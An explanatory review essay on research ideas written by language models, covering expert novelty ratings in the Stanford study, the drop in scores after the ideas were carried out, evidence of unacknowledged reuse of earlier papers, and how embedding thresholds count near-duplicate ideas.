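# Low diversity of research ideas generated by language models, despite high ratings for novelty

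## How can ideas be novel one by one and repetitive as a set?

A large language model is a program trained on a vast amount of text to write replies to instructions. Researchers now ask such models for research ideas, each with a problem worth studying, a method that might solve it and an experiment to test the method. Some want a few suggestions for their own projects, while others build software that also runs the experiments and drafts the paper. An idea generator, or generator for short, is the model that writes the ideas and any software around it.

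*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) found that researchers who did not know which proposals came from a language model rated its ideas as more novel than those of fellow experts. Yet only about one in twenty of the model's raw ideas was not a near copy of another. Developers mostly use a language model to choose among thousands of ideas, and it is far from clear that such a model detects the repetition.

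### From an instruction to a shortlist

Si and colleagues at Stanford University built a simple idea generator, and later, more elaborate systems use the same basic design. It starts with a topic, such as new prompting methods that make a language model better at stating how sure it is of an answer. (A prompt is the instruction given to a model, and a prompting method is a way of wording it.) The model, a mid-2024 version of Anthropic's Claude, first searches Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, collects up to 120 papers and scores them for relevance. It then writes 4,000 short "seed" ideas on the topic. The prompt contains a few example ideas and, half the time, the titles and abstracts of ten papers that the software picks at random from the highest-scoring ones. It also lists the titles of all the ideas so far and explicitly asks the model not to repeat them.

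Software then deletes the near copies, and the model expands each remaining idea into a full proposal. A filter removes proposals that match a published paper or that a university laboratory could not afford to carry out, but these make up only about 1% of the proposals. Finally, the model compares the remaining proposals in pairs to rank them, and the human reader receives those at the top.

A reader who wants perhaps ten ideas might still ask for 4,000, because good ideas are rare and text is easy to generate. In *DeepScientist*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran a system for a month on three problems in AI. It generated about 5,000 ideas and tested about 1,100 of them in experiments. Of these, 21 led to an advance, or roughly one in 240 of all the ideas generated. The work took more than 20,000 hours on graphics processors, or some 18 hours per idea tested. *CodeScientist* (2025) reports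 a comparable figure from a smaller pilot, in which a system tested 100 ideas without human help and produced two candidate discoveries. Most of that system's ideas were very similar to one another, and duplicates were one reason an early, fully automatic version was inefficient.

When so few ideas succeed, testing a near copy of an idea adds little to the chance of finding one that works. Poor selection also lowers that chance, because a good idea may never be tested. Weng and colleagues call filtering the new bottleneck of automated science.

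### Two properties that come apart

Novelty is how far a single idea departs from existing work. Reviewers in the Stanford study scored it from 1 to 10 on a form that defined most of the scores. A 1 meant that many identical ideas already existed, a 5 that there were differences but too few for a new paper, a 6 that there were probably enough for one, and an 8 that the idea differed in major ways from all existing work. Existing work meant any paper that had appeared online before July 2024. Judged novelty is the score a person or model gives on such a scale, and it can be wrong. The form did not cover the other ideas from the same generator.

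Diversity is how much the ideas in a set differ from one another, so it cannot be judged from a single idea. Sameness is not always a fault. Dhingra (2026) points out in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* that people want a model to name the same capital of France every time, but want varied ideas when brainstorming.

Two seed ideas from the Stanford generator, both on the topic of stating uncertainty, show how ideas can be novel individually but repetitive as a set. "Quantum Superposition Confidence Prompting" has the model imagine that it is several experts at once. Each expert answers the question and gives a confidence between 0 and 100%, and the spread of those figures is the measure of uncertainty. "Quantum Superposition Prompting" has the model list several readings of a question at once, give each a weight, and then work through "measurement" prompts that turn the list into probabilities.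 If nobody had published anything like either idea, a reviewer who saw only one of them could fairly rate it highly for novelty, whichever one it was. Ten proposals this similar could therefore each be novel and together amount to about one line of research.

A set of ideas can also be diverse even if none of them is novel. For example, a researcher could measure a model's confidence in an answer by asking the model for a percentage, by asking the question twenty times and counting how often the answers agree, or by using the probabilities the model assigns to its own words. These methods have little in common, so they form a diverse set, but none is novel because researchers had published versions of all three before 2024.

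The diversity of a set of ideas can also change while their average novelty stays about the same. In *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) compared five ways of choosing the papers that a model reads before it writes ideas, on 15 machine learning topics. With four of the five, the pooled ideas were 10 to 18% more diverse than ideas that the same models wrote without any papers, but average novelty changed little between methods. The scoring may partly explain why novelty changed so little, since a language model rated it on a five-point scale. Still, the scores for individual ideas would not have revealed most of the effect of the choice of papers.

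### When two ideas count as the same

Finding the repeats among 4,000 ideas by hand would mean comparing almost eight million pairs (4,000 × 3,999 ÷ 2). Software can do this quickly, but searching for shared words is not enough. Dhingra cites work on fiction in which language models reused the same plot elements in differently worded stories. Similarly, a research idea can reappear under a new title.

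The usual solution is an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. A small neural network produces the list, and it is trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. Si and colleagues used a free network called all-MiniLM-L6-v2. It turns a sentence into 384 numbers and was trained on more than a billion pairs of sentences, according to Qualcomm's *MiniLM-v2*, a page about a version for phones.

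Each list can be pictured as an arrow in a space with 384 dimensions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two such arrows point the same way:

cosine similarity of a and b = (a · b) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

Here a · b is the result of multiplying the first numbers of the two lists together, then the second numbers, and so on, and adding up the products. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products are 12 and 12, which add up to 24. Both arrows have length 5, so the similarity is 24 ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96. A similarity of 1 means the arrows point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. Researchers subtract the similarity from 1 to measure difference. The diversity figures of Wang and colleagues are the average of that difference over all pairs of ideas in a set.

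Counting repeats also requires a cut-off. An idea is a near-duplicate, and counts as a repeat, if its similarity to an earlier idea in the set exceeds a stated threshold on a stated measure. Si and colleagues read through some pairs and settled on a threshold of 0.8. "Fractal Uncertainty Decomposition" and "Semantic Fractal Decomposition" have a similarity of 0.81, so whichever came second counts as a repeat. Both break a question into smaller questions, and those into smaller ones again, ask the model to rate its confidence at every level, and combine the ratings into one figure. They differ in details, such as when they stop splitting and how they combine the ratings.

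The two quantum ideas score 0.77, so the same rule counts them as different, though many readers would disagree. A threshold of 0.75 would have marked that pair as a repeat, but it would also have marked more pairs elsewhere, perhaps some of them wrongly. No threshold is naturally correct, and developers choose one to suit their purpose. For example, the system in *TrustResearcher* (2025) merges two of its own ideas when they score above 0.85 on a different measure, Jaccard similarity (the share of elements that two texts have in common), but keeps an idea only if its cosine similarity to every retrieved paper is below 0.7.

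How much hangs on such choices is clear from Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Enhancing Research Idea Generation through Combinatorial Innovation and Multi-Agent Iterative Search Strategies*, who measured both properties with the same embedding program:

novelty = share of ideas whose closest published paper has a similarity below 0.5

diversity = share of ideas whose closest fellow idea has a similarity below 0.8

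They applied the two formulas to three generators. In their own, several copies of a model play researchers with different backgrounds. The other two were the Stanford generator and NOVA, which plans its literature searches in rounds.

| Generator | Diversity | Novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and Zhang's own | 0.898 | 0.133 |
| NOVA | 0.867 | 0.107 |
| Stanford | 0.680 | 0.067 |

Differences in measurement explain most of the apparent conflict between the Stanford result and the bottom row, where about two thirds of the ideas are distinct and hardly any are new. An idea counts as old if its similarity to the nearest paper is 0.6, but still counts as distinct if it is that similar to its nearest neighbour in the set. The sample size matters too, because Chen and Zhang took 75 ideas from the Stanford generator, which leaves far less room for repeats than 4,000. The counting rules also differ.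 Si and colleagues compare each idea only with earlier ones, while Chen and Zhang compare it with all the others. If two ideas out of ten are identical and the rest are distinct, the first rule gives nine distinct ideas and the second gives eight.

The comparison is more informative when the scoring method stays the same. When Chen and Zhang ran their generator on OpenAI's GPT-4o instead of the Chinese model DeepSeek, the generator's novelty score rose from 0.133 to 0.151 and its diversity fell.

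### Why models do the judging

Someone has to choose which ideas to test, and expert review is slow and expensive. Si and colleagues paid their reviewers $25 per review, and each review took about 32 minutes on average. Getting a single opinion on each of 4,000 ideas would cost $100,000 and take more than 2,000 hours of expert time, for one topic. Short seed ideas would be faster to review than the full proposals those reviewers read, but not by enough to make the plan practical. There is also no quick automatic check, like running code to see whether it crashes. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that an idea's value is only weakly observable at the start because it depends on experiments that nobody has run.

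So developers use a novelty judge, a language model they prompt or train to rate how novel an idea is. It returns a rating in seconds and needs no recruiting. Often it also rates other qualities, such as feasibility or likely impact.

In pointwise judging, the model scores each idea on its own. In DeepScientist, for example, a model reviewer gives each new idea three whole-number scores from 0 to 100, for usefulness, quality and value as exploration, and the system tests the idea with the highest weighted sum. The method is simple, and *LigBench* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that evaluations of generated ideas often rely on it. Its weakness is calibration, because a 70 may not mean the same thing each time or correspond to anything outside the model. *SciDER* (2026) states that absolute scores are so noisy that choosing from a small pool by score is effectively random, so its judges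 rank ideas in batches instead.

In pairwise judging, a model sees two ideas and picks the better or more novel one. Si and colleagues tested both direct scoring and pairwise judging on papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. The models were poor at predicting a paper's score directly. But when shown one accepted and one rejected paper, the best model picked the accepted one 71.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This tested the general quality of papers with finished experiments, so it does not show that the same model can rank the novelty of bare ideas. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) uses pairwise judging to predict which of two ideas will do better on a given benchmark, again to shorten the list of ideas to implement.

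Comparing every pair of ideas is impractical for large sets, since 1,000 ideas make 499,500 pairs. Developers instead borrow methods from sport. The Stanford generator runs a Swiss-system tournament, which pairs ideas with similar running scores and gives the winner of each match a point. Five rounds for 1,000 ideas take 2,500 comparisons. Others use Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which a win over a strong opponent counts for more than a win over a weak one. *EvoScientist* (2026) justifies using Elo on the grounds that it can give a stable ranking from noisy verdicts without calibrated scores.

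None of these methods shows the judge the whole set, and some developers have added a separate component to deal with repetition. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe a Google system in which a "Ranking agent" runs an Elo tournament and a "Proximity agent" calculates how similar the hypotheses are, groups them and helps remove duplicates. The system also uses those similarities to arrange the matches, so that similar hypotheses are more likely to meet. A judge may therefore compare two near-duplicates side by side, but the match still ends with a decision about which is better.

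## Do experts rate model-written research ideas as more novel than experts' ideas?

In 2024, experts rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than other experts' ideas, by about 0.8 points on a 10-point scale. Si and colleagues collected 298 blind reviews of ideas by the model and by researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. The model's ideas scored higher on novelty in all three of their statistical tests. This is solid evidence about ratings but weaker evidence about the ideas themselves, because the lead disappeared once researchers had carried out some of the ideas, and because experts who searched for sources traced about a quarter of the model-written documents they examined to earlier work.

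### How the comparison worked

Si and colleagues tried to remove differences in subject and writing style that could sway reviewers, since a model might choose safer subjects than people do or write more smoothly. All the ideas concerned prompting methods, which researchers can test without much hardware, and each fell under one of seven topics: social bias, coding, safety, multilingual tasks, factual accuracy, mathematics and uncertainty. The 49 human writers picked their topics, and for each human idea the model supplied one on the same topic.

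The people and the model worked from the same instructions, example and template, which had fields for the problem, motivation, method, step-by-step experiment plan, test cases and fallback plan. A language model then rewrote all the proposals in one style, and the first author checked that each human proposal had kept its content. In a small trial, experts who tried to tell the rewritten model ideas from the human ones were right half the time, no better than guessing. The model ideas were still longer, averaging about 1,190 words compared with about 900 for the human ideas.

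The writers came from 26 institutions, and most were doctoral students. They had ten days and spent five and a half hours on average. Each earned $300, plus another $1,000 if their idea was among the five rated best. Of the 79 reviewers, 72 had already reviewed for major AI conferences or journals. Some reviewers had also written ideas, but nobody reviewed their own. Each idea received two to four reviews, and every reviewer saw at least one human idea and one model idea.

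The study compared three groups of 49 ideas: human ideas, the model ideas ranked highest in the model's own tournament, and ideas that the first author picked by hand from the model's proposals to estimate how good model ideas can be when a person chooses them. Seventeen ideas were in both model groups, so the results for those groups are not fully independent.

### The scores, tested three ways

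| Average score (1 to 10) | Human ideas | Model ideas, ranked by model | Model ideas, picked by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

On the novelty scale, a 5 means an idea is not different enough for a new paper, and a 6 means it probably is. The average human idea scored just under 5, and the average model idea scored between 5 and 6. This gap of 0.80 is a little under half the standard deviation within each group (about 1.8), so many human ideas scored higher than many model ideas.

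Could the gap be luck? The simplest test treats every review as a separate piece of evidence. Welch's t-test divides the gap between two averages by the uncertainty in that gap, which comes from the standard error of each average (here 0.16 and 0.17):

t = (5.64 − 4.84) ÷ √(0.16² + 0.17²) ≈ 3.4

If the two groups did not really differ, a value this far from zero would occur less than once in a thousand times. Si and colleagues compared several scores at once, which makes it more likely that at least one difference will appear by chance, so they applied a Bonferroni correction. This raises each p-value (the probability of so large a gap arising by chance) to account for the number of comparisons. The corrected p-value for novelty was still below 0.01.

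However, reviews of the same idea are not really separate evidence, since an unusually original proposal with four reviewers counts four times. Si and colleagues therefore also averaged the reviews of each idea and compared 49 expert ideas with 49 model ideas. The gap hardly changed (4.86 for the experts' ideas against 5.62 for the model's), but with fewer data points the evidence was weaker (p = 0.03).

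A third problem is that some reviewers are more generous than others, and the generous ones might by chance have received more model ideas. Comparing scores given by the same reviewer avoids this problem. The 70 reviewers who scored both human ideas and the model's top-ranked ideas gave the model's ideas 0.94 points more for novelty on average (p < 0.01).

No other score gave as consistent a result as novelty. On excitement, the model's top-ranked ideas had a significant lead when the unit of analysis was the review or the reviewer, but not when it was the idea. On the overall score, the closest measure of an idea's quality, they had no significant lead in any test, though the hand-picked ideas did in two of the three. So reviewers found the model's own selection more novel than the human ideas, but not clearly better.

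Two of the three authors had expected no difference, which makes wishful thinking a less likely explanation for the result. The first author had expected the model to do better, and he picked the ideas in one of the model groups by hand, but his choices did not affect the group that the model ranked.

### How strong was the human side?

Of the 49 writers, 37 came up with a new idea for the study, and the other 12 used one they already had. On average, the writers ranked their submitted idea in the top 43% of ideas they had worked on. They were good researchers, but by their own account the ideas they submitted were fairly ordinary.

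The model's ideas were selected from a large pool, even allowing for the near-duplicates among its 4,000 seed ideas per topic. A survey of evaluation methods, *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), therefore treats the result as a comparison between a process with extensive sampling and retrieval and one that takes a single idea from each person, which seems right. For a developer, that may even be the relevant comparison, since a model can produce many ideas cheaply. But the result does not support the broader claim that models have more original ideas than researchers do, because nobody asked the researchers to pick their best from many ideas.

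The reviewers' written comments suggest another reason for the gap. Reviewers often described human ideas as known techniques applied to new problems, or as small changes to existing methods. One reviewer thought a human idea differed from program-of-thought, an established method, only by adding a step in which the model decides whether to use code. Another expected an idea to work but didn't consider it groundbreaking. People who know what tends to succeed may score lower on novelty because they choose to give up some of it for a better chance of a result.

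Reviewers complained that model-written ideas were vague about implementation, used unsuitable datasets or rested on unrealistic assumptions. One asked how to compute the weighted sum in a step called "Constellation Formation". Vagueness might itself raise a novelty score, because it is hard to identify earlier versions of a method that the proposal doesn't fully describe. Still, 80 of the 298 reviews linked to papers as evidence that an idea was not new.

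Agreement between reviewers was low. Si and colleagues repeatedly split each idea's reviewers into two halves, used one half's scores to pick the top and bottom quarter of ideas, and checked whether the other half agreed on which were top and which were bottom. The halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same measure gives 66.0% for NeurIPS 2021 and 71.9% for language-model papers submitted to ICLR 2024, both of which review finished work. Random disagreement makes a difference between groups harder to see and does not create one, so it is no reason to dismiss the main result, though it does make the score of any single idea unreliable.

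The overall score correlated strongly with excitement (0.85, where 1 is a perfect correlation) and novelty (0.73), but only weakly with feasibility (0.10). People who read only a proposal seem to reward ideas that sound new and exciting, and barely penalize those that would be hard to carry out.

### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested this in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. They recruited researchers, let each name preferred topics, and randomly assigned each a human or model idea from those topics without revealing its source. Participants had three months to run the experiments and write a paper of at least four pages. Of the 66 who started, 43 finished, 19 with human ideas and 24 with model ideas, after spending an average of 103 hours each. Almost all the others left for personal reasons, but one project ended because the idea was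 too vague to carry out without inventing the method.

Participants were not allowed to change an idea's core method, but they could change experimental details, such as the dataset or the comparison methods. They made about three such changes per idea in both groups. Then 58 experts, who did not know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the papers and code.

| Average score (1 to 10) | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | Model ideas before | Model ideas after |
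|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the human ideas held steady on everything except the overall rating. Scores for the model ideas fell by one to two points on all four measures (novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall rating), and each drop was significantly larger than the change for the human ideas. The human ideas ended with higher scores on all four, but with only 43 projects, none of these differences is significant when each idea counts once. When every review counts separately, the human lead is significant on excitement, effectiveness and the overall rating, but not on novelty.

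The reviews help explain why ratings of untested ideas were so generous. Without results, reviewers tended to assume an idea would work. One wrote that a model-written idea on reducing bias would merit acceptance at any conference if the experiments worked. When the ideas were carried out, the results were often disappointing. For example, a method called "Empathetic Cascading Networks" did not clearly beat a basic prompt asking for empathy.

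Some model ideas had also proposed more than the participants could carry out. "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting" had scored highly for excitement partly because it proposed ratings by native speakers. The participant used ratings by a language model instead to save time and money, and a reviewer then criticised the lack of human evaluation. In all, participants replaced a planned human evaluation in this way for six model ideas and no human ones. When Si and colleagues left those six out, the model ideas' scores still fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores.

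### What a fall in the novelty score can mean

A 1.05-point drop in novelty scores is odd, because novelty depends on how an idea compares with earlier work, and running an experiment changes neither the idea nor the earlier work. Reviewers judged the projects in both groups about equally faithful to the original ideas (6.5 and 6.4 out of 10). So the drop must come from how people rated the ideas, either before or after the experiments.

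The second set of reviewers may have had more information. A familiar procedure can appear under an unfamiliar name in a proposal, but a paper with code has to show what the program does. If so, the later score is the better measure, and the early lead was partly due to how the ideas were described.

Reviewers' disappointment with the results may also explain the fall in novelty scores. Novelty and excitement scores were already correlated at the proposal stage (0.72), and reviewers may be less inclined to call a method original after reading that it does not work. Consistent with this, model ideas' scores fell least on novelty and considerably more on overall score, effectiveness and excitement, and reviewers commented far more on results and experimental rigour than they had at the proposal stage. If so, the fall is weak evidence about novelty, since a method can be new and still not work.

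A later cutoff date may also have contributed to the fall. The form for the finished projects counted papers published before December 2024 as existing work, while the earlier form stopped at July. Other researchers could have published similar work in those five months. But the human ideas had the same change in cutoff and lost only 0.01 points, so the date can explain the fall only if new papers were more likely to resemble the model ideas than the human ones.

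Lucky first scores can explain little of the drop. Ideas chosen for high scores usually score lower the second time, because part of the first score was luck. But these ideas were assigned at random, and the 24 model ideas started with an average score of 5.78, close to the averages of 5.64 and 5.81 for the two full groups of model ideas.

Whichever explanation is right, the follow-up removes the model's lead in novelty, at least for these 43 projects. It does not show that human ideas are more novel, because the final scores of 4.90 for human ideas and 4.73 for the model's are statistically indistinguishable (p = 0.59). The participants working on human ideas spent longer on them, 113 hours against 94, although they reported knowing their topics less well. The extra time could have helped the human ideas on effectiveness, but it is harder to see how it would have affected novelty.

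### Searching for the source

Reviewers in both Stanford studies had no particular reason to suspect that a proposal was copied. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) told 13 experts to assume plagiarism and search for the original work.

The experts examined 50 documents. Thirty-six were new proposals that Gupta and Pruthi produced with the Stanford code, from 500 seed ideas per topic instead of 4,000. Twelve experts each named a topic they knew well, received five proposals on it and checked three. The other 14 documents were examples that developers had already published: four of the Stanford proposals and ten papers by The AI Scientist, a system that also runs experiments and writes them up.

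The scale ran from 1 for a completely original document to 5 for one whose method matched one or two earlier papers point by point. A 4 meant that a significant part of the method came from two or three earlier papers without credit. Whenever an expert gave a 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi wrote to the supposed source's authors and adjusted the score based on their reply.

After those replies, 12 of the 50 documents (24%) still had a score of 4 or 5. Including cases where the source's authors could not be reached raises the count to 18 (36%). Only two documents received a 1. The published examples did worse than the new proposals, with confirmed scores of 4 or 5 for five of the 14 examples (36%) and seven of the 36 proposals (19%).

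One of the five was "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", a Stanford proposal for measuring how sure a model is of its answers. Its reviewers had given it an average overall score of 6, well above the average for either human or model ideas. Gupta and Pruthi matched each part of its method to a part of a 2023 paper by Lin, Trivedi and Sun. The proposal's "resonance graph", for instance, is the earlier paper's "weighted adjacency matrix", a table of how similar the model's answers are to each other. Lin, Trivedi and Sun confirmed the match.

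The Stanford generator's filter for proposals that match published papers should catch such cases. A model searches for related papers and compares the closest ones with the proposal. To find where this fails, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write disguised versions of 480 known papers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised the copying 88.8% of the time when it was given the original alongside the disguised version, but only 51.3% of the time when it had to search for the original. The difficulty is mostly in finding the right paper, which is also hard for a human reviewer with half an hour per proposal.

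Gupta and Pruthi's paper won an Outstanding Paper award at the 2025 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), but its peer reviewers had raised serious objections, mainly that the experts never examined any human proposals. People who expect copying will find resemblances, and nobody knows how many of the 49 human ideas in the Stanford study would have passed the same inspection. Gupta and Pruthi replied that the search was like looking for bugs in code, where people who expect bugs find more of them and others can then confirm each one.

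When asked to confirm the experts' scores, the researchers who wrote the source papers lowered them in more than half of the cases, by one point in a third of cases and by two or more in 22%. The experts had evidently overestimated the copying, although 12 cases still counted as plagiarism after the correction. The researchers who wrote the source papers aren't ideal judges either, since they have an interest in getting credit for their own work. One of the 13 experts was also the first author of the plagiarism study.

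In place of a human control group, Gupta and Pruthi used a language model to extract complaints about copying from old peer reviews of 990 conference papers. The rate of serious complaints ranged from 0.8% to 6.3% depending on the conference, far below the 24% for model-written proposals. But their own argument weakens this comparison, because they hold that reviewers miss copying when they are not looking for it, and the conference reviewers were not looking for it.

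The developers of The AI Scientist replied that many of the overlaps were omissions of a kind common among human authors. The word "plagiarism" suggests an intent that nobody has demonstrated, and a model could arrive at a known method without copying it. But a method that somebody has already published is not new, however the model came to propose it.

By a rough calculation, the borrowing could account for most or all of the model's lead in novelty. If 24% of the model's ideas in the Stanford study had close predecessors, and reviewers who knew this had given those ideas a 2 for novelty instead of the average 5.64, the model's average would have dropped by 0.24 × 3.64, or about 0.87 points, which is more than its lead of 0.80. With the 19% rate of the new proposals, the drop would have been about 0.69, leaving a lead of about 0.11. Both figures assume that no human idea would lose points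 under the same scrutiny, which is surely too generous to the human experts.

### Other fields and newer models

The Stanford study had experts blindly rate the novelty of model-written ideas and fresh human ideas on matched topics. Nobody appears to have repeated this comparison with a newer model or in another field, so the result is still limited to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from mid-2024, and to research about prompting. Several later studies are similar enough to be informative.

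Some studies compare model-written ideas with work that researchers had chosen to write up as papers, and in these the human work does better. Blind reviewers in *IdeaTaste* (2026) scored model proposals below human papers on most criteria. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026), experts preferred research questions drawn from recent papers to questions written by models. These findings need not contradict the Stanford result, because researchers have usually picked the question behind a paper over their other ideas, whereas most of the Stanford writers submitted an idea they had thought of that week or the week before.

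In the largest survey of scientists, reported in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science rated model ideas derived from their own papers. They favoured ideas that resembled their own, and they cared more about whether an idea was probably true than about whether it was new. The Stanford reviewers' overall scores, by contrast, closely followed novelty. One possible reason for the difference is that a failed prompting experiment wastes far less than a failed experiment in a biology laboratory. The scientists were also comparing the ideas with work they knew very well, so a model's idea was less likely to seem new merely because they had not seen it before.

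Xuemei Gu and Mario Krenn asked more than 100 research group leaders to rate over 4,400 ideas that the pair's system had tailored to them. The leaders called a quarter of the ideas interesting, according to Frontier's *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs* (2026). This is evidence that models produce suggestions worth reading, but it is weak evidence about whether models or experts are more original, because an idea can be interesting without being new.

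A study of 936 papers by AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) gives clearer evidence that models' ideas are less novel. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* reports that only 20% of the agents' papers introduced a new method, concept or problem setting, compared with 89% of human preprints, and that the human papers also scored higher on novelty. The agents chose their own hypotheses within broad themes set by people, and without further direction they clustered around small variations on existing benchmarks. However, language models gave the novelty ratings, and experts might have rated the papers differently.

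## How many different ideas does a model give when asked for thousands?

In 2024, Si and colleagues had a language model write 4,000 short research ideas on a topic, and only about 200 were not near-duplicates of earlier ones. This is good evidence that a model repeats itself heavily when given much the same prompt thousands of times, but it is a poor estimate of how many ideas the model could produce, because the count also depends on the similarity threshold, the prompt and the number of ideas requested. Later models still repeat themselves in smaller tests, and models from different companies give more similar answers than different people do.

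### How the count worked

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the ideas in batches. Each idea had a title and a few sentences on the problem, existing methods, motivation, proposed method and experiments. Si and colleagues kept the ideas short to fit more of them into the same amount of output. The prompt told the model not to repeat earlier ideas but listed only their titles, so the model could propose the same method again under a new title.

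Software then compared each idea's embedding with those of all earlier ideas on the same topic and counted the idea as a repeat if any cosine similarity was above 0.8. Later ideas therefore had more chances to count as repeats, from none for the first idea to 3,999 for the last.

Si and colleagues plotted the results in order of generation, averaged over their seven topics. The share of new ideas fell from batch to batch, and the running total of distinct ideas eventually levelled off. About 5% of all the ideas were distinct.

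### Why the total stops growing

A simple calculation shows how such a curve can arise. Suppose a model has 200 ideas on a topic and picks one at random each time, with equal chances. The probability that a particular idea has not appeared after n picks is (199/200)ⁿ, so on average:

distinct ideas after n picks = 200 × (1 − (199/200)ⁿ)

After 200 picks, this gives about 127 distinct ideas, because many picks repeat an earlier idea. After 1,000 picks it gives about 199, and the next 3,000 picks add only the one remaining idea.

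Real models give some ideas much more often than others. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Time was a river in 80.5% of the 750 answers. The next most common comparison, a sculptor, appeared in 18.4% (some answers offered several metaphors), and 23 of the 37 comparisons appeared in fewer than seven answers each.

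With unequal chances, the formula becomes a sum over all the ideas, where p is the probability of picking a given idea:

distinct ideas after n picks = sum of (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)

For example, suppose a model gives one of 50 common ideas 96% of the time, each equally often, and one of 1,000 rare ideas the other 4% of the time. The table compares this model with the one that has 200 equally likely ideas.

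| Ideas requested | Distinct ideas: 200 equally likely | Distinct ideas: 50 common, 1,000 rare |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 127 | 57 |
| 1,000 | 199 | 89 |
| 4,000 | 200 | 198 |
| 8,000 | 200 | 324 |

After 4,000 requests, the two models have produced almost the same number of ideas, but one has none left and the other still has about 850 that have not appeared. The model with rare ideas would still be adding about 35 new ones per thousand requests, whereas Si and colleagues describe a plateau, which fits a nearly exhausted supply better. Even with a plateau, there may be ideas so rare that 4,000 requests would hardly ever produce them, so the model they tested may be able to produce more than the 200 that turned up.

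### Are the repeats real?

Si and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.8 by reading pairs of ideas. Their appendix shows three ideas about uncertainty, each with its closest match. The least similar pair, which scores 0.70, consists of "Adaptive Precision Boundary Probing" and "Contextual Confidence Oscillation". The first has a model widen or narrow a confidence interval until its precision suits the question. The second has a model stop at checkpoints while it works through a question, state its confidence and explain any change. Both methods make the model revise its confidence, but testing them would require different experiments.

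The other two pairs are the "quantum" ideas, at 0.77, and the "fractal" ideas, at 0.81. The fractal ideas describe the same method and differ only in details, and the quantum ideas are nearly as similar. Judging by these three pairs, 0.8 is a reasonable threshold and perhaps a lenient one.

However, three pairs are a very small sample, and a puzzling one. Si and colleagues say they chose the ideas at random, but two of the three have no match above 0.8. If 95% of all ideas match an earlier one, a random sample of three would include two or more such ideas less than 1% of the time. The examples may come from a smaller set, or the uncertainty topic may be less repetitive than average. The appendix contains only one pair that the rule treats as a repeat, so readers cannot tell what a typical repeat looks like.

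This matters because even rare errors add up over thousands of comparisons. Imagine a generator that never repeats itself, and software that wrongly matches one in every 200 pairs of different ideas. The second idea then has a 199/200 chance of counting as new, the third has a (199/200)² chance, and so on. The sum over 4,000 ideas is:

1 + 199/200 + (199/200)² + … ≈ 200

The curve then plateaus just as it would for a model that has only 200 ideas. The calculation assumes that the errors are independent, whereas real errors would probably cluster among ideas with similar vocabulary. Nobody has shown that the software made errors this often, and the fractal pair suggests that at least some matches are correct. Still, a plateau alone cannot prove that a model has run out of ideas. Someone would also have to read a random sample of the matched pairs to check how many are correct.

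Some of the matches are probably false, because all the ideas on a topic address the same question under the same headings, which raises their similarity even when their methods differ. Schaeffer and colleagues measured this effect in answers to everyday prompts, such as requests for a metaphor. Pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, depending on how the researchers sorted the answers into ideas.

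Those rates cannot apply to the Stanford count. If the software had wrongly matched even 20% of the pairs of different ideas, only about five ideas would have remained, by the same calculation as before. Schaeffer and colleagues used a different embedding network, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, and a score of 0.8 may not mean the same thing in both networks.

Embeddings of whole texts are also only a rough guide to meaning. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had people rate how similar in meaning the two answers were in each of 90 pairs. The ratings had a correlation of 0.417 with the similarity of whole-text embeddings, and 0.606 when the same embedding network compared the answers sentence by sentence.

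Another possible source of error is the rule that an idea counts as a repeat if it resembles any earlier idea, including one that is itself a repeat. A series of ideas could move in small steps from one method to a quite different one without any after the first counting as new.

Even a large matching error would not change the main finding. If half of the matched pairs were false, the formula for equally likely ideas would give about 400 distinct ideas instead of 200, which is still 10% of the total.

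### One model, one prompt and no human group

The count comes from a single model and essentially one prompt, and the papers included in some prompts may have added to the repetition. Si and colleagues added papers to half of the prompts to make the ideas more varied, but the software chose ten papers each time from the same 20, so any two of these prompts shared five papers on average. Wang and colleagues later found that ideas based on one set of papers were 6 to 18% less varied than ideas written without any papers, while combining ideas from different sets usually increased variety. Drawing from more than 20 papers might therefore have produced more than 200 distinct ideas.

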